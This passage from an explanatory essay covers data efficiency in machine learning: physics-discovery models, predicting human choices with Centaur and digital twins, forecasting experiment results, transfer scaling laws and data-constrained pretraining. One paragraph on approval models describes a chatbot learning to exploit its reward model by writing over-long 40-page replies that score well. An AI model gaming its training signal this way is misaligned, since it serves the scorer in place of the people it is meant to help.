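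In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to the network's design. It had trained on 20 billion tokens, so a shortage of data was an unlikely cause. One problem was that Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. At the start of training, the network treated neighbouring bins as no more related than distant ones. It never fully learned how the bins were arranged in space, so it couldn't calculate the distances that Newton's law requires. Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. The network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had.

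To get from Kepler to Newton, they limited how much of the past the network could see. For short time steps Δt, Newton's law gives the next position r from the last two:

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM · r(t)/|r(t)|³ · Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term is the sun's pull, where GM measures the sun's strength. A network given a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse and continue the curve without calculating this pull. A network given only the last few positions has too little of the curve to fit an ellipse, and Liu and colleagues found that it represented the force instead.

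This is encouraging, because a small change in design achieved what training on billions of tokens had not. The assumption that the future depends only on the immediate past is also general enough to hold for much of physics. But the researchers knew which law they were looking for. To find an unknown law, they would have to guess which restriction would help.

Engineers can also build in much more prior knowledge. In *Physics 101*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2016) filmed 101 objects sliding, falling, floating and hanging from springs, and put the equations for these situations into their network. For example, if a ball dropped from height H bounces back to height h, its bounciness is √(h/H). This let the network estimate hidden properties from 17,408 clips without anyone labelling them. Because the network was given the laws that Vafa's network did not learn, it only had to learn the properties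 of the objects.

### Only the physics of 1911

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of whether an AI system can discover a new law. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He would regard success as a sign of artificial general intelligence.

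The test provides far more information than three frames of an apple. By 1911, astronomers had measured the drift in Mercury's orbit, Riemann's geometry was over 50 years old, and Einstein had published special relativity, the forerunner of general relativity. The system would also start with centuries of experiments in which people had isolated one variable at a time, which titotal says the webcam lacks. It would still have to find the idea that fits all of this together.

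A failure would be hard to interpret, because the system might reason poorly only because it was trained on too little text. Far less text survives from before 1911 than the trillions of tokens used to train current models. A success would also need checking, because a modern footnote in a scanned book could reveal the answer, or a designer who knows Einstein's theory could steer the system towards curved space.

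## Predicting how people will react

A program that predicts people can't practise against itself as a Go program can, because no exact simulator of a customer exists. Every sample therefore takes up a real person's time. People also answer the same question differently on different days, whereas a network that learns physics from video can rely on the laws staying the same.

People's reactions may change because someone predicted them. For example, a shop's model might learn from old sales records that a discount in the last week of the month brings in customers. Once customers notice the monthly discount, they stop buying in the first three weeks, and the old records become misleading.

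The price of a sample varies greatly. For *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019), Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues paid people 75 cents and a small bonus to choose between gambles in 20 problems. At that rate, their 242,879 judgements cost roughly $9,000 before bonuses. Observing how a town reacts to losing its largest employer costs far more, and nobody can collect thousands of such samples.

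### Measuring a prediction against people's own consistency

Suppose Maria answers 100 yes/no questions and answers them again two weeks later. She gives the same answer to 80 of them, so her test-retest agreement is 80 percent. A model that predicts 68 of her answers correctly has an accuracy of 68 percent. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a common way to adjust for this kind of inconsistency by dividing the model's accuracy by the person's test-retest agreement. For Maria, this gives 68/80, or 85 percent.

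That figure overstates how much the model gained from information about Maria. If she gives the population's most common answer to 60 of the 80 questions, a model with no information about her can score 75 percent by always predicting the most common answer. Information about her added only eight correct answers out of a possible 20.

A model's accuracy can also exceed her test-retest agreement. If she has a 90 percent chance of saying yes to each question, her two sets of answers agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts yes is right 90 percent of the time. The limit on the model's accuracy is the noise ceiling, which *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) defines as the best achievable performance given the irreducible randomness in people's responses. It corresponds to irreducible error in learning theory.

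The average behaviour of a large group is easier to predict than one person's behaviour, because the random part of each person's behaviour mostly cancels out. A model may correctly predict that 62 percent of people will accept an offer without being able to tell whether a particular person will.

### Choosing between gambles, from scratch

Most people would rather keep what they have than take a 50/50 chance of winning or losing $100, although the average result is the same. Psychologists have built theories of such choices for decades. The best known, prospect theory, gives a gamble the value

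V = Σ π(pᵢ) · v(xᵢ)

where xᵢ is a possible payoff and pᵢ its probability. The function v describes how good or bad a payoff feels, and π how people distort probabilities.

With little data, these theories are hard to beat. Bourgin and colleagues compare methods on a 2015 competition to predict what share of people would pick each gamble in 90 choice problems. An ordinary neural network trained from scratch had a typical error of 27 percentage points. BEAST, a theory that combines a gamble's average payoff with four human tendencies, such as assuming the worst outcome, had a typical error of 10 points.

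Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on 9,831 problems, over 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They trained networks on about 9,000 problems and tested them on the rest. Some networks had to keep the form of a classic theory and learn only its functions, such as v and π, while others had no such restriction.

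| Model | Problems where it predicts the more popular gamble |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with a learned v | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory, with learned v and π | 82.3% |
| Mixture of classic theories | 84.2% |
| Unrestricted network | 84.8% |

After training on a quarter of the data, or over 2,000 problems, a learned v beat every version that theorists had proposed. For prospect theory, a fifth of the data was enough. The unrestricted network needed more data than either of these but performed best in the end, and Peterson and colleagues use it to estimate how well any theory could do. The mixture, which picks a classic theory to suit the problem, came close to the unrestricted network with less data because its form ruled out many implausible explanations.

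The same approach has worked for choices that depend on another person. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) trained a network on over 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 two-player games, and the network predicted people's choices better than the leading theories. These networks learned from scratch within a few thousand problems, but every problem had the same simple format. A dozen or so numbers fully describe a pair of gambles, while a situation like a quarrel can hardly be described that way.

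### Practising on a theory before meeting people

To give a network what psychologists already knew, Bourgin and colleagues generated about 100,000 new gambling problems, used BEAST to predict what people would choose, and trained the network to reproduce those predictions. They then fine-tuned it on real human choices in very small steps, to correct BEAST's mistakes without erasing what the network had learned from it. In the 2015 competition, this cut the typical error from BEAST's 10 points to about 7.

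They also collected their own dataset of 13,006 problems to see how much the first stage reduces the need for human data. With 1 percent of the training set, about 100 problems, the typical error was 13 points for the pretrained network and 20 for one trained from scratch. With all 10,400 problems, both errors were just under 10 points. With about 400 problems, the pretrained network did slightly better than a random forest, a standard method based on decision trees, trained on all 10,400.

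As in the ten-flavour example, transfer saves a lot of data only when data is scarce. The hundred thousand simulated choices took almost no computation to generate, but the theory behind them came from decades of experiments on people.

### Ten million choices on top of a language model

A language model is trained on many descriptions of how people behave, so it can serve as a much broader prior than a theory of gambling. Binz, Akata and colleagues tested this in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) with a model called Centaur. They rewrote 160 psychological experiments as text, including memory tests, slot-machine games and planning tasks, to create Psych-101, a dataset of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people.

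The researchers froze the language model Llama 3.1, which has 70 billion parameters, and trained a small addition equal to 0.15 percent of its size. They adjusted the addition only to reduce errors in predicting people's responses, ignoring errors on the other words. Training took about five days on one graphics processor. The dataset has 254 million tokens, about 1/20,000 of the number used in Olmo 3's main pretraining stage.

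Binz and colleagues trained their model on data from 90 percent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments missing from the training data. One replaced a familiar story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and another added a third option to a two-option task. A third experiment used logic questions, which they had deliberately kept out of the dataset. The table converts their scores into the typical probability that each model gave to the choice a person made.

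| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions | 19% | 15% | none available |

Before any training on Psych-101, Llama predicted people's choices in familiar experiments almost as well as psychological models fitted to those tasks. It had therefore learned a good deal about how people choose from pretraining. The study doesn't give a transfer ratio, though, because nobody trained the same network on Psych-101 from random parameters.

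Centaur's input includes everything the person has done earlier in the session. In two experiments where Binz and colleagues could estimate a noise ceiling, this history let Centaur exceed it, because the standard estimate ignores patterns across a person's answers. When Centaur predicted each answer without this history, it did only about as well as the psychological models, at roughly half the ceiling. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from the person's earlier answers, which aren't available when someone faces a situation for the first time.

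### What critics found in Centaur

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the input for the four tasks on which Centaur did best. When they deleted the instructions, or replaced them with an order to always press J, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychological models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the choices, it still outperformed them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues. For example, someone who has pressed J ten times in a row will probably press it again, whatever the task is about.

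Such habits are real, and using them to predict behaviour is legitimate. But they don't help predict how people will respond to something new, which is what a policymaker or employer usually wants to know. Centaur did perform significantly better with the genuine instructions, so it evidently makes some use of them.

Generating realistic behaviour is also harder than predicting the next choice. Binz and colleagues had Centaur play three tasks on its own, and its results resembled people's. But Musslick (2025) reviewed its suitability as a stand-in for participants and found that the behaviour it generates systematically diverges from human data. According to O'Grady (2025), critics have pointed out that it recalls too many digits and responds with superhuman reaction times. These are flaws in a model of people, which should share their limits.

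The choice of underlying language model also matters. *Synthetic Personalities* reports a finding from Psych-201, a successor to the Centaur dataset, that the training which turns a language model into a chatbot systematically makes it less like people. Training on human behaviour can have the opposite effect. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies left out of its training, the model's predictions matched the spread of human answers 36 percent better.

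### Forecasting an experiment before anyone runs it

Social scientists usually want to know the effect of a treatment, such as how much a leaflet raises support for a policy. They compare the average response of people who received it with that of people who didn't. A language model can try to predict this difference from a description of the experiment, without any of its data.

*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, published in 2026, covers 70 US survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The researchers had GPT-4 simulate the answers of many different Americans, then compared the simulated groups to predict each effect. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, about as strongly as people's pooled forecasts did. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues give the correlation as 0.85 in an earlier version with slightly different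 counts, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. The correlation remained high for studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory can't explain the result.

Predictions can correlate highly with real effects and still get their sizes wrong. If a model predicted exactly double every real effect, the correlation would be perfect. GPT-4 did systematically overestimate the effects, which matters little for choosing the best of ten leaflets but a lot for deciding whether any of them is worth printing.

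*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested how well newer models predict the size of effects. Without internet access, the models read economists' registered study plans and forecast 1,459 effects from 36 papers that came out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra was scored only on the 862 effects from 21 papers released since May, because its training data ran until the end of April. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, which is less than one point on a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. Using the average effect from the other papers as the forecast gave a median error of 0.082 standard deviations.

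A forecast's accuracy can be expressed as the size of a human trial that would be equally accurate. In a simple trial with n people in each of two groups, the measured effect has an expected squared error of 2/n from chance alone, in squared standard deviations. Vivalt reports each model's mean squared error after subtracting the noise in the published results, for the 19 papers since May that allow this correction. Setting that error equal to 2/n and solving for n gives the number of people needed in each group.

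| Forecast | Mean squared error | People per group in an equally accurate trial |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.0383 | 52 |
| Average of the other papers | 0.0323 | 62 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0245 | 82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0145 | 138 |

By this rough measure, Astra's forecast is about as accurate as a trial of 280 people. Using it could save a study a lot of recruiting, though a trial of several thousand would still be much more accurate. The models' uncertainty estimates were also useful. For five of the six models, the ranges meant to contain 80 percent of the results contained between 75 and 83 percent.

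Vivalt's sample favours easy cases because it includes only studies with detailed plans and results that match them closely. Models also tended to make better forecasts for studies with longer descriptions.

### From averages to Maria

Several teams have built "digital twins", models that answer as a particular person would. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* describes the best-known attempt, in which Joon Sung Park's team interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and gave the interviews to a language model. The model reproduced each person's answers to a large US social survey 85 percent as accurately as the person did when retaking it two weeks later.

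*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports results from another project, Twin-2K-500, which collected over 500 responses per person. Its twins predicted new answers with 71.7 percent accuracy, which was 87.7 percent of people's own consistency. They reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects researchers checked, so a twin can predict most of a person's answers correctly and still miss how a change in the question would alter them.

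As with Maria, the useful comparison is with a model that doesn't know who the person is. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) made this comparison for personality questionnaires, using text that people had written. In many cases the predictions stayed close to the population average, which gives a low average error because most people are near the average. They were least informative about people with unusual traits. GPT-4 did somewhat better on some traits.

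*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared what people wrote with what their own twin and a random twin wrote. The average distance was 0.11 for their own twin and 0.13 for the random one. Since the spread within each group was about 0.1, a person's own twin wrote only slightly more like them than a random twin did. Similarly, in Psych-201, describing a person to an ordinary chatbot did not improve its predictions of that person's choices.

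Predicting an individual therefore takes data about that individual, and even a two-hour interview or 500 answers don't make the predictions fully accurate. Some of the information needed may not be in the person's earlier answers.

### Predicting which answer people will prefer

Chatbot developers use predictions of people as part of training. They show raters two answers to the same request and record which one each rater prefers. They then train an approval model, usually a pretrained language model that has been adapted to give each answer a score s. The scores predict the choice through

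P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

A lead of 1.1 points corresponds to a 75 percent chance. The chatbot then practises on new requests and learns to produce high-scoring answers. The approval model approximately simulates the raters, so a fixed number of human comparisons can support any amount of practice.

Disagreement among raters limits an approval model's accuracy too. If 75 percent of raters prefer one answer in every pair, no model can predict more than 75 percent of the choices, and two random raters will agree only 62.5 percent of the time. Learning theory's formula for noisy labels gives a rough estimate of how many comparisons are needed. If pretraining has narrowed the plausible standards of approval to 2^50, about 32,000 comparisons guarantee, with 99 percent confidence, an accuracy within 5 percentage points of the best of those standards. With 2^1000 standards,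 the guarantee takes about 560,000 comparisons. Halving the permitted gap quadruples the number required. A real approval model may need far fewer comparisons, because the formula covers the worst case.

The guarantee also holds only if new answers resemble the ones raters compared, and training the chatbot makes its answers less like them. An approval model may have learned correctly that raters like thorough answers. If the raters never saw a 40-page reply, the model may give one an excellent score, and the chatbot will learn to write 40-page replies. Developers can collect comparisons of the new answers, but they have to pay for human data again.

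### Unfamiliar settings and lasting effects

Forecasts become less accurate as questions move beyond the average effect of a simple treatment. *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) repeated 154 psychological experiments with GPT-4 in place of people and recovered 76 percent of the main effects. According to *The AI interviewer*, the study recovered only 47 percent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another, as when a leaflet persuades young people but annoys older ones.

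The same drop appears outside standard surveys. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, the correlations were lower for 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, though expert forecasters did no better. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) tested a language model on 276 field experiments, and *The AI interviewer* gives its accuracy as about 78 percent. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that the results were worse for studies about gender and for non-Western settings. Binz and colleagues also acknowledge a strong bias towards Western, educated and rich participants in Psych-101.

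Group experiments also differ from the usual survey. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had copies of GPT-4o discuss foreign-policy decisions, either as equals or as advisers to a leader. The simulated treatment effects had the same direction as the human ones in five of six comparisons. This is only weak evidence, since random guessing would do at least that well 11 percent of the time, and GPT-4o's training data may have included descriptions of the human experiments, which were published in 2022.

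There is much less evidence about lasting effects. Most behavioural data comes from single sessions of an hour or less, and Vivalt's main results combine outcomes measured after different lengths of time. In all of these studies, people responded without knowing what a model had predicted, so the results can't show how people adapt once someone acts on the predictions. The shop would need new sales records from after its customers had noticed the discounts, because the old records don't show what customers do when they expect a discount.

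## Language-model experiments on transfer and scarce data

Centaur had no counterpart trained from scratch, so its results don't show how much less human data it needed because it started from a language model. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) made that comparison for computer code in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*. They trained networks of many sizes on Python code, some from scratch and some after training on a lot of English, and measured how much less Python the second group needed.

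They compared networks by their loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. An average loss of 3 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 5 percent. At an average loss of 2, the probability is about 14 percent.

### How much Python English can replace

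Hernandez and colleagues pretrained transformers of many sizes on 24 billion characters of web pages, books and Wikipedia, then fine-tuned them on Python. They also trained networks of the same sizes on Python alone. Suppose a pretrained network reaches a certain loss after fine-tuning on D_F characters of Python. A network trained from scratch needs more Python to reach the same loss, and the extra amount is the effective data transferred, D_T. When Python is scarce, it follows a power law:

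D_T = k · D_F^α · N^β

N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. For transfer from English text to Python, the fitted constants are k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a network with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python (perhaps 10,000 short lines), D_F^0.18 is about 9.7 and N^0.38 is about 774, so D_T is 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or about 142 million characters. Without the English, the network would need about 475 times as much Python, which means the transfer ratio n(K)/n(0) is about 0.002. The researchers measured a figure nearer to 1,000 times for this case, so the fitted formula can be off by a factor of two.

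The web text presumably contained some Python, which would make the transfer look larger than it was. Before any fine-tuning, the larger networks predicted Python about as well as if they had trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3 percent of the English text. To test whether hidden Python explained this, Hernandez and colleagues added that much Python to the pretraining text. If the text had already contained the same amount, the effective amount of Python should have doubled. It rose by a factor of 4.5, so they concluded that most of the original effect was real transfer from English.

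Larger networks transfer more. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies D_T by 2.4, slightly more than increasing the amount of Python a hundredfold does. When the amount of Python was small and fixed, making networks larger soon stopped improving those trained from scratch but continued to improve pretrained ones. A company that can't get more data in its own field may therefore benefit from fine-tuning a bigger model.

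Replacing half of the English with programming languages other than Python raises the effective data transferred in the example above from 142 million characters to about 545 million, a factor of just under four. With almost no Python, the factor is about 11. Hernandez and colleagues had guessed that it would be higher, and they concluded that training on Python itself is much better than training on similar languages.

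### Why the saving shrinks

The exponent of 0.18 means that D_T grows much more slowly than the amount of Python. The formula gives these values for the same network:

| Python used for fine-tuning | Effective data transferred | Python needed from scratch, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 characters | 142 million | about 475 times |
| 3 million | 215 million | about 73 times |
| 30 million | 326 million | about 12 times |

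A network can learn from English some of what it needs for Python, such as the words used in comments and variable names, and how to keep track of something mentioned much earlier. A network trained from scratch on enough Python learns these things too, and at that point training on English first no longer gives an advantage.

The formula stops working when Python is plentiful. Hernandez and colleagues fitted it only to cases with at most a tenth of the Python a network needs to get within about 1 percent of its best achievable loss. With far more Python, pretraining could do harm. Their smallest networks, with about a million parameters, performed worse with pretraining than without it, even with 10 or 100 times the Python they should have needed. The researchers call this ossification, because the pretrained parameters seem to become too rigid to adapt. They did little to optimize the fine-tuning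 process, though, and larger networks might not have the problem.

Fine-tuning also saved computation when the dataset was small, not counting the cost of pretraining.

### The loss that pretraining can't remove

Hernandez and colleagues varied the size of the network and the amount of Python, but not the amount of pretraining. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, kept the size at 2.8 billion parameters and used 15 versions of one model, saved at different points during its pretraining. Barnett fine-tuned each version on small samples from five datasets and fitted the results with

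L = (A · p^(−α) + G) · f^(−β) + E

where p is the number of pretraining steps, f is the amount of fine-tuning data and E is the irreducible loss. The constants differ from those in the Python formula, although some of the letters are the same. With more and more pretraining, the term A · p^(−α) shrinks towards zero and leaves G, the transfer gap. Only data from the new domain can reduce what remains.

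G is hard to interpret by itself because β also differs between datasets. The last column below therefore shows how far the loss would remain above its minimum after unlimited pretraining and 1,000 tokens of fine-tuning, calculated from the fitted constants.

| Dataset | Transfer gap G | Loss still above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies from an invented universe | 2.57 | 1.10 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 | 0.55 |
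| Emails from the company Enron | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Genome of a house cat | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Recent mathematics papers | 0.17 | 0.11 |

It makes sense that the invented biographies have the largest gap, since no other text contains those facts, and that mathematics papers, which resemble many older papers, have the smallest. The cat genome's small gap is more surprising. Barnett attributes it to the model finding very little structure in the genome, whose estimated irreducible loss of 2.68 is far above that of the other datasets. A list of random digits would have a small gap for the same reason. A small gap can therefore mean either that pretraining covers the domain well or that the domain has very little structure to learn.

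The Enron emails are another reason for caution, because they were in the pretraining data but have a larger gap than mathematics papers written after the model's training data was collected. The fine-tuning samples were also tiny, at most 1,100 tokens, or about two pages of text. Barnett didn't test whether larger models have smaller gaps.

Measuring the gap reliably would help developers decide how to spend their money. More pretraining is usually the cheaper way to improve when the gap is small, but data from the new domain is a better use of money when the gap is large. Barnett speculates that the gap between cheap data and real tasks may largely determine how hard fields such as robotics are to automate.

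### Heart recordings

Doctors have to label each electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, so data for a new clinical task is expensive. In *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?*, Li, Bonassi and colleagues (2026) measured effective data transferred on six such tasks. Their transformers had already learned to recognise six common heart conditions from a collection of 2.3 million recordings. On every task, fine-tuning these transformers took less data than training from scratch.

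The fitted constants look very different from those for Python. On three tasks with diagnostic standards similar to those of the pretraining data, the exponent on the amount of fine-tuning data was between 1.78 and 2.59. For structural heart disease, which is further from the pretraining data, it was 0.42. Hernandez and colleagues had proposed that a smaller exponent means two domains are closer together, but here the closer tasks had larger exponents. An exponent above 1 also means that the amount of data saved by pretraining grows faster than the amount of fine-tuning data. That can't continue for long, because a network trained from scratch would eventually perform just as well.

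The exponent on network size was negative on all six tasks, so smaller pretrained networks saved relatively more data. This may be because the networks had learned from labels for only six conditions. Networks of this kind stopped improving on the pretraining task at around a million parameters. Li and colleagues also estimated their constants from smoothed curves, so the exact values are doubtful. The definition of effective data transferred works well outside language, but the constants, and even their signs, have to be measured again for each domain.

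How much accuracy pretraining adds also depends on the task. The researchers compared published models by how often each ranked a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. On one standard set of diagnoses, the best pretrained model scored 0.969 and the best model trained from scratch scored 0.962. On identifying the patient's sex from the recording, the scores were 0.941 and 0.823.

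### How far a larger network can replace data

Transfer needs a related domain with plenty of data. A developer that has already used the whole web as that domain needs another way to reduce its need for new data, and the obvious one is to use more compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining compute grows about fourfold each year, while the amount of web text grows by about 3 percent.

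The best-known formula for trading one against the other comes from Chinchilla, a 2022 language model from DeepMind:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the loss from having a finite network, and the third is the loss from having finite data.

The formula can be used to work out how much data an infinitely large network would save. Compute is roughly proportional to N·D, so for a fixed amount of it, a larger network means fewer tokens. At the best balance, a small shift from one to the other doesn't change the loss, which requires

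α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

The loss from finite size is then β/α times the loss from finite data. An infinitely large network has no loss from finite size, so its loss from finite data can be 1 + β/α times as large before the total returns to where it was. Since that loss is proportional to D^(−β), the number of tokens can shrink by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The factor depends only on the exponents α and β. DeepMind's original fit has α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, which gives a factor of about 8.5. A 2024 refit by the research group Epoch AI has α of about 0.35 and β of about 0.37, which gives about 7.

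Most of the possible reduction in training data comes well before a network becomes infinitely large. With the original exponents, a network ten times larger than the size that minimizes compute needs 3.7 times fewer tokens but about 2.7 times as much compute. A network a hundred times larger than that size needs 6 times fewer tokens but about 17 times as much compute. Some critics cite the low limit on this reduction as evidence that size alone can't make AI as data-efficient as people.

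However, DeepMind fitted the formula to networks that saw nearly all of their data once, and it may not hold for huge networks with little data. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained networks of five sizes on 100 to 400 million tokens, making many passes over the same text. Quadrupling the data reduced the loss more in larger networks, whereas under the Chinchilla formula the reduction should be the same at every size. A formula that lets size and data interact fitted their results with less than a third of the Chinchilla formula's typical error. If the same pattern holds at much larger sizes, cutting the data would raise the loss of an infinitely large network more than the Chinchilla formula predicts, and the real saving would be below 7.

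### Training on the same text many times

The calculation also assumes that the training method stays the same, and a better method might save more. Kim and colleagues looked for one by training networks on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation. The usual approach soon failed because networks that were too large, or trained for too many passes over the text, began to memorise it, and their loss on new text rose. A network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

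Their main remedy was stronger weight decay, a standard technique that discourages memorisation by pulling every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. The best setting for the larger networks was about 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss fell steadily as the networks grew. They then trained an ensemble, a group of networks that learn from the same text but start from different random parameters, and averaged the networks' predictions. Each network learns somewhat different patterns, so the averaged predictions are better than those of any single network.

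| Method with 200 million tokens | Loss | Data saved, compared with the usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method, well tuned | 3.75 | – |
| Strong weight decay, infinitely large network | 3.43 | 2.29 times |
| Infinitely large ensemble of infinitely large networks | 3.17 | 5.17 times |

The two lower rows are extrapolations from fitted curves. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained, with five networks of 1.4 billion parameters each, cut the data needed by a factor of 3.75. They tested up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their curves suggest that the saving would stay about the same with more data.

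Running an ensemble takes a lot of computation, because every network has to process every request. The researchers therefore had an ensemble of eight small networks generate text, and trained a single small network on this text together with the original. The single network kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage. Much of the extra computation can therefore be done once, during training, instead of on every request.

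The largest data saving in the study is for mathematics. Kim and colleagues took a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters and trained eight copies of it on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Combined, the copies scored an average of 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests. A single copy trained on the full collection of 73 billion tokens scored 39.2 percent, so the researchers report a 17.5-fold saving of data. That probably overstates the method's benefit, because the copy trained on 73 billion tokens used an earlier study's settings, which weren't very good. On the 4 billion tokens, just updating the parameters after smaller batches of text raised the average from 30.6 to 34.5 percent. Better settings might have raised the score on the full collection too.

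Later work has gone further on ordinary text. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) describes results from a benchmark that provides 100 million tokens of web text and sets no limit on compute. An ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter networks, with 18 billion parameters in total, matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens, which is a tenfold saving in data. This figure is not directly comparable with the ceiling of 7 to 9 for an infinitely large network because the baselines differ. The ceiling is relative to a network with the best balance of size and data, and Q Labs' standard model may not have had that balance.

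Smaller improvements can add to these. Xu and colleagues trained networks on each passage twice, once as written and once with random words hidden. Added to strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much data, but it roughly doubled the computation at each training step.

### Training on brackets and grids before language

Training on artificial patterns, which a computer can generate without limit, could also prepare a network for language. In one version, the network first learns to predict sequences of brackets in which every opening bracket is eventually closed. In another, it predicts the next state of a grid of symbols, and to do so it must infer a hidden rule that determines each cell's next symbol from its neighbours. Neither task contains any words, but both require the network to keep track of information across a long sequence, as language does.

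Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, describe an experiment in which training on 164 million tokens of grids lowered a language model's perplexity by 5.7 percent. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss fell by about 0.06. In October 2026 they published a re-examination, which first reproduced a similar gain of 5.4 percent. Then they changed the scale of the random numbers that initially represent each token. This improved the ordinary model by 9 percent and eliminated the benefit of the grids, which had apparently been making up for poorly scaled starting values.

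With good starting values, training on artificial patterns first still helped when text was very scarce and the extra computation was not counted. Networks with 336 million parameters did better if they trained on brackets or grids before training on 50 or 100 million tokens of text. With a billion tokens of text, the earlier training no longer made a difference.

Stern and colleagues next gave every method the same total compute, so training on patterns left less compute for language. Under this limit, adding patterns never gave a lower loss than training on language alone. Even with just 100 million tokens of text, repeating the text worked better than training on patterns. A larger test, with 881 million parameters and 50 billion tokens, also showed no benefit. One possible reason is that the networks forgot the patterns as soon as they moved on to text. Mixing in patterns throughout training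 prevented this but didn't clearly improve the networks' language.

### Which gains survive at equal compute

Researchers measured none of the large data savings from ensembles at equal compute, because they set out to find what unlimited computation can do. The usual ratio of parameters to data would pair 200 million tokens with a network of about 10 million parameters. Kim and colleagues' best ensemble had five networks, each 140 times that size, and each apparently made about 16 passes over the text. That is on the order of 10,000 times the arithmetic of a single pass by the smaller network. Training on more text would be a better choice for anyone who could get it.

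The improvements that clearly need no extra resources are corrections to the standard method, such as better starting values and smaller batches, but a developer can make each correction only once. Transfer from an existing model also needs no extra resources if someone else has already done the pretraining.

Whether equal compute is the right test depends on the domain. A laboratory that trains on the whole web can compare the price of more computation with the price of more text. A hospital with 2,000 recordings of a rare disease can't buy another 20,000 at any price, but it may be able to afford a thousand times more computation because its dataset is so small.

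### A language from one grammar book

The networks described so far learned each domain by adjusting their parameters to many examples. People often learn a new subject partly from a textbook, which explains the rules directly. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested whether a language model could learn Kalamang, a language of Indonesian New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, in a similar way. The web contains almost no Kalamang, so the models could hardly have learned it during pretraining. The researchers put material from a grammar book, a word list and a set of translated sentences into the models' input, then asked them to translate new sentences.

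Translations were scored from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of letters they shared with a correct translation. The best models scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang. A person who had studied the same material scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

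In a sense, this is very efficient learning, since the model had a few hundred thousand tokens to work with and its parameters didn't change. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024) tests a grammar book's explanations of the rules separately from its translated example sentences, and finds that nearly all of the benefit comes from the example sentences. A small translation model fine-tuned on these sentences did about as well as a large language model given the book.

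The paper also examines individual translations. In one sentence, the model came closest to translating "coconut leaves" correctly when it had only the book's example sentences. It translated the sentence worst when it had the entire book, perhaps because the explanations interfered. These are single cases, and the researchers could judge only the translations into English, because none of them speaks Kalamang.

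The models tested on Kalamang seem to have learned mostly from examples rather than explanations. In the papaya example, this would mean relying on hundreds of tastings that one piece of advice from a local could replace. This limits models less in subjects whose textbooks are full of worked examples, such as school mathematics, than in subjects whose rules appear mainly as prose. The analysis is from 2024, and current reasoning models may learn more from explanations because they can look up a rule and apply it step by step.

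### Lower loss and better skills

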